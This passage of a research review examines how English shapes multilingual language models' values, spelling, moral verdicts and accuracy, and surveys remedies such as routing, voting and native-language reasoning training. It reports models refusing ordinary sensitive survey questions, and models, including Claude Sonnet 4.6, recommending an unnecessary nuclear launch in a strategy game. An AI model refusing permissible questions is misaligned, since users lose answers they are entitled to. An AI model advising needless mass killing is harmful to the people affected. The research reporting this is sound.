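The moral questionnaire is the weaker of the two instruments because, unlike the World Values Survey, it barely separates Chinese people from Americans. The average Chinese answers on the questionnaire were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the Western position in models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese team, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, did not move towards Arab values. The paper attributes this pattern less to training data than to the instrument, a ten-question survey in English. The survey can't explain everything, because the skew that Haslett and colleagues found persisted in longer surveys in Chinese.

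Nobody outside the companies knows the training data well enough to determine the cause. Haslett and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the large share of English text, the copying of answers from American models, and training models to be harmless. The third fits the results of the moral questionnaire, where Americans and models gave their highest ratings to statements about care, while Chinese respondents gave those statements average ratings.

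*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that safety training contributes. It compares 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 sensitive questions, such as those on gender equality and religious tolerance, models often refused to answer. When they refused, the probabilities they gave to the possible answers were closer to the surveys (0.718, where 1 is a perfect match) than the answers they gave freely (0.690). The gap is small and may partly reflect which questions models refuse, since the refused and answered questions are different.

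### American English as the default

The lean also shows in wording, and here researchers can trace it back to the training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and looked for them at each stage of making a model:

- **Training text.** American forms were more common in all six large collections of text that they examined, and in all 21 datasets used to train models further. In those 21 datasets, 76% of the 28.9 million matches were American.
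- **Tokenizers.** British vocabulary took more tokens in all nine tokenizers. GPT-4o's needed 2.57 tokens for the average British word and 2.21 for its American counterpart.
- **Predictions.** Ten model versions all found the British form of a sentence less probable, even when both forms had the same number of tokens.
- **Output.** When the researchers asked ten models to answer in English, 66% to 79% of the answers counted as American. When they asked for British English, 30% to 70% still did.

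To classify a text, they looked up its short phrases in American and British books and compared the frequencies with

$$\text{LR}(g) = \log_2 \frac{f_{\text{American}}(g)}{f_{\text{British}}(g)}$$

A phrase $g$ that is twice as common in American books scores +1, and one that is twice as common in British books scores −1. The method adds up the evidence for American and for British English, giving more weight to phrases whose frequency differs clearly between them. It classified 93% of a set of news articles correctly, so some of the answers to British requests that it labels American are misclassified.

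StableLM 2, a British-made model, answered encyclopedic questions in American English 74% of the time by default and still did so 70% of the time when the researchers asked for British English. It split all the word pairs exactly as GPT-4's tokenizer did, which shows how an American convention can pass into a model built elsewhere.

Nayeem and Rafiei test the training text against an even split between American and British English. That standard is debatable, since the United States has about five times as many people as Britain, though schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia also follow British conventions. The results show which variety of English usually serves as the bridge, but American spelling is not itself a bridge effect, because it disappears when the model answers in Korean.

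Models may keep some English-speaking habits when they work in another language. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) asked people and models to interpret words for "this" and "that". In one condition with "that", Chinese speakers split almost evenly between two readings (52.0% and 44.5%), while 81.5% of English speakers chose the same one. Models answered in much the same way in both languages, and their pattern was closer to the English speakers'. Because this happened even with Chinese questions, the skew was already in the models and did not depend on an English prompt.

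Translating an English answer back into the user's language can also change its tone, even when the content stays the same. Google Translate and GPT-4 preserved style worst when translating into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, according to *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025).

### Does asking in a language bring out its speakers' values?

Most studies since AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) find that the language of the question changes a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the language's speakers. That early paper found that models fit a culture better when the prompt is in its dominant language. If this held generally, it would suggest that going through English makes answers fit other cultures less well.

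Zahraei and colleagues put 864 survey questions to their 26 models in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. Asking in the native language lowered the match with local surveys by 0.050 on average, which puts answers almost half a point further off on a ten-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including those specialised in Arabic. The researchers can't tell whether the models processed these languages poorly or encoded different values in them.

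In *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026), a model answered a values survey as matched Saudi and American characters. The gap between the Saudi and American answers was 87% as large as in the human data when the questions were in English, and 62% as large when they were in Arabic. The language of the questions seemed to matter more than the language of the character descriptions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), models got the same request in English and in the user's language, with the country named both times. Claude's answers were more collectivist in the user's language and Gemini's were more individualist, though neither shift was far beyond what chance could produce.

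*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For each combination, the model wrote passages for a position, passages against it and neutral ones, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. The wording of the requests accounted for 88% of the variation in this placement. Language accounted for 62% of the remaining variation and the choice of model for 12%. No language was consistently more conservative, and the shifts between languages matched measures of the speakers' cultural values no better than chance.

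All the models in that study received the same translated phrases, so a shift between languages could come from the translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about official questionnaires, whose Spanish and English versions may differ in content. The kind of question matters too. *GYROval* (2026) used structured scenarios and found only slight shifts between Russian and English, whereas an earlier study by the same team used single questions about attitudes and found that language mattered more than the choice of model.

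### Experiments that change only the route

#### Moral dilemmas in English and Chinese

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, come closest to the isolating experiment. Nine reasoning models judged whether the person telling a story had acted wrongly. There were 847 stories from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test, and each story appeared in both languages. The researchers told the models to reason in English or in Chinese, which gives all four combinations. If $Y(s,r)$ is the share of stories that a model condemns with the story in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$, the effect of the reasoning language is

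$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s} \bigl|\,Y(s,\text{Chinese}) - Y(s,\text{English})\,\bigr|$$

The effect of the story's language is measured by changing that language while the reasoning language stays the same. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 points on average, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese stories, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3.

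On the Chinese stories, however, changing the story's language reversed more individual verdicts than changing the reasoning language did in seven of the nine models. Many of those reversals must have cancelled each other out, while changing the reasoning language pushed verdicts more in one direction. For a single user, translating the question may therefore be as risky as having the model reason about it in English.

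The effect also ran in an unexpected direction, with models more lenient when everything was in Chinese than when everything was in English. On the Chinese stories they were already far more lenient than people, condemning 30% compared with 50% in the original test's labels, so English probably moved them closer to the Chinese labels. Only the severity of the models' judgments changed. Their priorities, such as whether they weighed loyalty above fairness, stayed much the same in all four conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88).

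Three problems limit the result. The most relevant condition here, a Chinese story with English reasoning, was the least reliable, because some models almost never reasoned in English when told to. Among the models that complied well, the reasoning language still had the larger effect, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. The instruction also told the model that it was a native speaker, so the model may have been playing a character as well as changing language. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts.

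#### A nuclear decision in Japanese

A much larger effect comes from Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. The model advises a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. The country is certain to win, its opponent cannot retaliate, and the model may still recommend a nuclear launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in these percentages of runs:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
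|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93 | 37 |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80 | 7 |

For someone writing in Japanese, the bridge effect is the difference between 7% and 80%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The reasoning also differed. In the main experiment, which did not specify a reasoning language, 80% of the Japanese responses in this scenario used moral terms such as "millions of lives", compared with 43% of the English ones, although the prompt contained no such terms.

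This does not show that English carries English-speaking values, though. Touchent has no data on what Japanese or English-speaking people would choose. The instruction about the language of reasoning also had a large effect. Without it, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch in 40% of English runs instead of 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch more often in French and Portuguese (100% of runs in each) than in English (53%) or Japanese (13%). Four other models nearly always recommended a launch, whatever the language.

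*GYROval* is a counterexample. The models it tested made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90% to 97% of cases. If those models reasoned in English, as most do, doing so hardly affected the values they expressed. Reasoning in English may have a large effect only when a model is already undecided.

#### Applying someone else's values

*MET* measures a related ability, applying a character's stated values regardless of the model's own. The model reads about a dilemma and the character's values, then judges whether the character would accept a certain action. Forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its score, but training it on its own correct native-language reasoning raised the score to about 2 points above that of the original, unforced model. The loss therefore seems to come from weak reasoning in those languages, not from any advantage of English for moral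 questions.

*MET* also reports that different moral theories help in different languages. Contractarianism, which bases morality on mutual agreement, helped in Korean and Chinese, and the paper links this to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. The link is weak because contractarianism goes back to European philosophers such as Hobbes, and the researchers picked out the most helpful of 37 theories after seeing the results.

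### How translated tests hide the lean

A test first written in English can hide a base skew, because the assumptions that cause the skew also earn marks on the test. Takase and Honda point to the US law questions in MMLU. A model that treats American law as law in general loses no marks on these, and the test has few questions where the American answer is wrong. A model can therefore score highly in Bengali and still lean strongly towards the United States.

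Moral tests have the same problem. *MET* gives the example of an American dilemma set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant, which becomes strange when translated into Korean or Hindi. *MET* adapts such details instead of translating them, for example by replacing Amazon with the Korean companies Naver or Kakao, but the dilemmas still come from English sources.

Collecting judgments from native speakers avoids this, but makes scores harder to interpret. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The low Hindi score could mean that the models' values differ from Hindi speakers' values or that the models understand Hindi poorly. The best model's explanations relied mainly on weighing consequences in five of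 the six languages, which fits an underlying skew shared across languages better than a separate set of values for each language.

Translated tests of social bias can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model look less biased. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), models' scores on individual English items correlated at 0.69 with their scores on a reworded English version, but at only 0.16 with their scores on the Hindi translation. Some preferences for a stereotype reversed after translation. A lower bias score in Hindi may only reflect a test that no longer measures the same thing.

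## Can a model keep the gains without always using English?

A model can mostly keep the gains without always using English. A model trained on plenty of reasoning in another language scores only about 2 to 4 points lower on average when it reasons in that language instead of English. Using English only for the questions where it helps can also work, though simple rules for choosing those questions are unreliable. Asking a question in several languages and combining the answers has helped little so far. Most of the tests cover maths, science and reading, and the few cultural tests found small differences between these approaches.

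The cheapest remedy is to use mixed-language demonstrations, which recover much of the accuracy that English ones lose. The remedies below take more effort.

### Choosing the route for each question

A developer can prompt the model to decide whether to translate into English. *No One Fits All* tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on Global-MMLU in ten languages. The model scored 82.8% when it could choose and 84.0% when it always translated.

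The researchers got better choices from a small classifier, which they trained to pick between DeepSeek-v3.1's answers from the two routes, mainly by how much their wording overlapped. The classifier's choices scored 82.3%, compared with 81.7% for always translating and 72.5% for the native route. A perfect chooser would have reached 88.3%, but that figure includes lucky guesses because it counts a question as solved if either answer is right. Running both routes also roughly doubles the computation, for a gain of 0.6 points over always translating.

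#### Rules based on confidence

In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested rules that need no training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions in nine languages, using the target-language text, the English text or both side by side. The questions came from Belebele, a reading test, and the science and maths parts of MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has ten options per question.

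Under their confidence rule, the model first answers from the target-language text. It answers again with both texts if the first answer looks unreliable. To judge this, the researchers use the logit lens to read the answer that the model favours at several earlier layers. They choose the layers whose confidence best matched their accuracy in a small trial. The model switches to both texts if

$$c_{\text{final}} < \tau_{\text{final}} \quad \text{or} \quad \bigl(\hat{y}_{\text{final}} \neq \hat{y}_{\text{early}} \ \text{and} \ c_{\text{early}} \geq \tau_{\text{early}}\bigr)$$

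where $\hat{y}$ is the favoured answer, $c$ is the confidence in it, and the thresholds $\tau$ come from trial data. So a switch happens when the last layer is unsure, or when the earlier layers confidently prefer another answer.

A second rule works on whole groups of questions. It looks for groups in which the model is often wrong, poorly calibrated and still confident. For those, the prompt makes the model reason in the target language, then in English, and then reconcile the two. These are the accuracies in Urdu and Yoruba, the two low-resource languages:

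| Model and test | Target language only | English only | Both | Confidence rule | Group rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reading | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, reading | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 71.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama, science and maths | 23.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, science and maths | 28.6 | 35.9 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 51.4 |

Mitra and Agrawal report gains of 25 to 38 points on low-resource reading over using the target language alone. But for Qwen, always using English was better on reading than either rule. In the middle group (Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili), Qwen scored 86.6% with English alone, 69.3% with the confidence rule and 63.0% with the group rule.

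The figures are also unstable. The low-resource results rest on 158 reading questions and 92 other questions. When given both texts, Qwen scores 81.7% on low-resource reading in one comparison, 56.4% in another and 49.3% in a third, so the comparisons evidently used different set-ups.

The rules took 1.0 to 2.4 times as much computation as a single target-language answer. This excludes translation because the benchmarks supplied the English text. A real system would need a translator, whose errors would lower the scores. The confidence rule also requires access to the model's layers, which most commercial models don't provide. Neither rule has been tested on cultural questions.

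#### Teaching a model to call a translator

Kang and Kim noticed that when a reasoning model misunderstands a question, its reasoning trace often expresses uncertainty, but the model gives a confident answer anyway. Their method, LUAR, trains the model to call a translator when this uncertainty appears.

For each training question, the model makes four attempts from the original text and four with a correct English version added. Translation counts as useful if it raises the share of correct attempts by at least 50 percentage points. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct answer without translation gets 1. A correct answer gets 1.1 if it follows a useful translation and 0.9 if it follows an unnecessary one.

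LUAR trained Qwen3-4B on 20,000 English maths problems that GPT-4.1 had translated into Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The model then scored 8.4 points higher on average than the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That comparison favours LUAR, because its model could call GPT-4.1 as a translator during the test and the other model could not. The LUAR model did learn when to call the translator, using it rarely for high-resource languages and often for low-resource ones, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data.

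An earlier method, from *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), adds a translation only when a separate detector finds a misunderstanding. It also helped most in low-resource languages. But when Kang and Kim ran it with Qwen3-8B on hard maths, it flagged 63.5% of the questions already in English for translation.

Both methods were built around maths and science, and neither has been shown to detect questions that would lose a cultural detail in translation. Ye and colleagues did include cultural questions when they trained x1 to choose its reasoning language. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) takes a simpler approach, adding a final step to translate-then-solve. The model receives the original question again, along with the English reasoning and answer, and a prompt to answer in the cultural context of the original language.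 This requires one more model call and may let the model recover what the translation lost.

### Combining answers from several languages

A model sometimes solves a problem in Korean or Spanish that it fails in English. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how much a user could gain from this by testing three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on GPQA science questions and MGSM maths problems in 17 languages.

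The answers were scored in two ways. The upper bound counts a question as solved if any of the answers is right, while a majority vote takes the most common answer. Suppose the model answers A in English, A in French, B in Thai and C in Korean, and C is correct. The upper bound counts this as a success, but the vote returns A. Users don't know which answer is right, so they can only use something like the vote.

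The table compares four English attempts with one attempt in each of four languages on GPQA, averaged over random choices of attempts or languages:

| Model | English, any correct | English, vote | Four languages, any correct | Four languages, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.9 | 53.6 | 70.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 48.8 |
| Distilled R1 70B | 74.3 | 62.9 | 75.5 | 60.0 |

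Using several languages raised the upper bound by 1 to 4 points and lowered the vote by 1 to 3.

The upper bound is also less impressive than it looks, because GPQA questions have four options. Someone who guessed at random four times would include the right answer with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.68$$

and with 17 guesses the figure is 99%. Qwen's 70.0% is therefore about what guessing would reach. Gao and colleagues report that 17 languages could ideally raise GPQA accuracy from about 45% to about 90%, but much of that rise would come from any set of varied answers. MGSM answers are numbers, so lucky guesses matter less there, but the models already solved about 90% of the problems.

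Voting fails because the correct answer often comes from only a few languages, and adding more languages adds more wrong votes. Having the model judge its own answers mostly did worse than voting. Qwen picked a correct Thai answer 7.4% of the time and a wrong English one 39.3%. When the prompt let Qwen choose its languages, it chose English over 99% of the time.

Voting has worked slightly better elsewhere. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) had Gemma 2 9B answer each MGSM problem in 11 languages. The majority answer was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a vote over ten English attempts, a difference of seven problems. Voting over 110 answers per problem got two more problems right, and some languages lowered the score.

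These tests also start from questions that already exist in every language. A user with one question would need to translate it into several languages and generate a full answer in each. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) moves this work into training by teaching a model to give the same answer in different languages. The training made Qwen2.5 7B much more consistent on MGSM, but a model can still give the same wrong answer in every language.

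None of these voting experiments includes a test of cultural knowledge. Voting could well make answers worse on such a test, because a correct answer in one language could be outvoted by answers in languages where the model knows only a more famous custom.

### Training a model to reason in the user's language

Models lose accuracy when forced to reason in a language other than English. Training them to reason in that language can show how much of the loss comes from the language itself and how much from lack of practice.

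#### Equal training in both languages

In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) had Gemma 3 27B translate about 500,000 English examples with long reasoning traces into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language, they then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B for the same amount, about 10 billion tokens each. Both versions used questions and answers in that language, but one reasoned in that language and the other reasoned in English.

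These are the average scores on five tests of school maths, contest maths, science, general knowledge and code. The "layer swap" column is explained below.

| Language | Native reasoning | Native reasoning with layer swap | English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

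Native reasoning scored 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than English reasoning. Most of the gap came from the AIME contest problems, where native reasoning was 5 to 8 points behind in four of the languages and 12 points behind in Swahili. On Swahili school maths, though, native reasoning scored higher (93.2% against 89.7%).

The language of the training questions mattered much more than the language of the reasoning. A version trained on English questions with English reasoning averaged 38.0% on the Swahili tests. Training on Swahili questions raised this to 67.0% with Swahili reasoning and to 70.5% with English reasoning.

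#### The layer swap

Lasbordes and colleagues also measured how training had changed each of the model's 36 layers. The changes were similar across all six languages in layers 13 to 22 but differed near both ends of the model. The researchers then replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French model with those of the English model, with no further training. The French model still reasoned in French, and the swap closed 89% of the gap to English reasoning. The same swap closed 83% of the gap in German, 60% in Swahili and all of it in Spanish.

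When the swapped block extended past layer 22, the French model began to reason in English. In Chinese, about 60% of traces switched back to English even with the original block, so the researchers used a shorter one, which closed 27% of the gap.

The swap suggests that a model's reasoning skill and the language it reasons in depend on partly different layers, which fits the evidence for a shared space in the middle layers. But the middle layers of the German and Chinese models did not help the French one, so the shared part was not equally good in every version. Lasbordes and colleagues attribute this difference to English-aligned representations inherited from the base model. Another possible cause is that only the English model learned from original text, while the others learned from machine translations.

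The researchers chose the block by its scores on the French tests, so the French result may be slightly inflated. They used the same block for German, Spanish and Swahili.

They ran one cultural test, Global-PIQA. Native speakers wrote its questions, more than half of which refer to local customs or culture. Across the five languages, native reasoning averaged 78.1%, English reasoning 78.9% and the layer swap 79.2%. These differences are small, with no sign that native reasoning helps with cultural questions.

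This remedy takes a lot of computing. Translating a billion tokens took about 750 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so the five translated sets, with 33 billion tokens in total, would take very roughly 25,000 hours before any training. The swap itself takes almost no computing for anyone who already has both models.

#### Mixing a little reasoning with other data

*Building Multilingual Bridges* describes a cheaper training method. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used it to train Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion weights. They mixed about two million English examples with reasoning, translated reasoning examples in 44 languages (fewer than 5,000 for most of them), and 4.9 million examples without reasoning in 67 languages.

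The trained model reasoned in the user's language in more than 93% of traces on each of six tests. The researchers compared it with a twin that had the same training except that its traces were in English. These are averages over the languages other than English:

| Test | Native reasoning | English reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Global-PIQA (everyday and cultural knowledge) | 70.7 | 72.3 |
| Macaron (cultural questions) | 39.8 | 42.6 |
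| PolyMath (harder maths) | 11.1 | 18.6 |

So native reasoning lowered scores by a few points on cultural questions and by more on hard maths. The twin is also a weak baseline for maths, since Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size that reasons mostly in English, scored 39.8% on PolyMath.

Smaller experiments showed why the mixture works. In languages with no translated reasoning data, raising the share of ordinary examples in the mixture from zero to 10% increased the share of native-language traces on school maths from 46% to 89%, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. When ordinary examples made up around 40%, the model began to skip reasoning altogether. Reasoning data in more languages also helped. In languages without such data, the share of native-language traces was 14% after training on English and one other language, 35% with two others and 60% with ten.

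Two shortcuts did worse. Averaging the weights of separately trained models kept accuracy high but made the model reason in English. Training on English first and other languages afterwards produced native-language reasoning, but accuracy fell and the model sometimes mixed up languages.

Training can also change the reasoning language outside maths. On the moral questions in *MET*, training raised the share of native-language reasoning in Qwen3-4B from under 1% to about 90%, without forcing the model to use that language.

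#### Rewarding the right language

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) trains a model with rewards instead of large translated datasets. Its method, M2A, starts from 1,000 English maths problems with worked reasoning and translates only the questions into other languages with Google Translate. The model earns one reward if it writes in the language of the question. Two other rewards measure how closely its reasoning matches the English solution, first as a whole and then sentence by sentence.

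Training with M2A raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on English school maths problems from 81.2% to 87.3%. In the ten other languages of MGSM, the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language stayed at 58.1%, whereas ordinary training on the English traces cut it to 21.9%. M2A therefore prevented the damage that English training usually does, but brought no gain in the other languages.

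The researchers also created GeoFact-X, a set of 3,000 factual questions about the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand. Training with M2A on part of the set raised accuracy on the rest from 26.2% to 32.0%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning (32.1%). M2A did better only when the question was in the language of the country it asked about (41.3% against 37.6%). GeoFact-X tests local facts rather than customs. Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the questions, so the set probably leaves out facts that models don't know.

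### A short practical guide

The best route depends mostly on how well the model handles the language and on whether the question depends on local knowledge. These are sensible first choices:

| Question | Language and model | Route to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, science or logic | The model is weak in the language | Translate with a strong outside system, then solve in English |
| Maths, science or logic | The model is strong in the language | Ask in the original language and let the model reason as it likes |
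| Local customs, food or history | The model is strong in the language | Ask in the original language, without translating |
| Local customs, food or history | The model is weak in the language | Try both routes and check the answer by web search |
| Facts in a supplied document | Any | Keep the document in its original language |
| Wordplay, grammar, letters | The model is strong in the language | Use the native route throughout |
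| Moral or political judgments | Any | Ask by both routes, and treat a changed answer as a warning |

Turning reasoning off can also help when a model looks up facts in a document. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested Qwen3-30B on German documents. Turning reasoning off gave the best results when one passage contained the answer, but the worst when the model had to combine several passages. Names are also worth checking, because in one case English reasoning changed the river Südask to "Sudask", while German reasoning kept the umlaut.

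If users need to read the reasoning, training a model to reason in their language is a better choice than instructing it to do so or prefilling the first words of its reasoning. In French or German, this should lower scores only slightly, except on very hard problems. A developer training such a model should first add questions in the target language to the training data, because in Swahili this raised the score by about 30 points, while the choice of reasoning language changed it by less than 4.

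The models in these experiments, except DeepSeek-v3.1, had between 3 and 72 billion weights, and the strongest current models probably gain less from English. A useful test before choosing a route is to run both on about a hundred questions that speakers wrote in their own language, and count only the questions where the two disagree.
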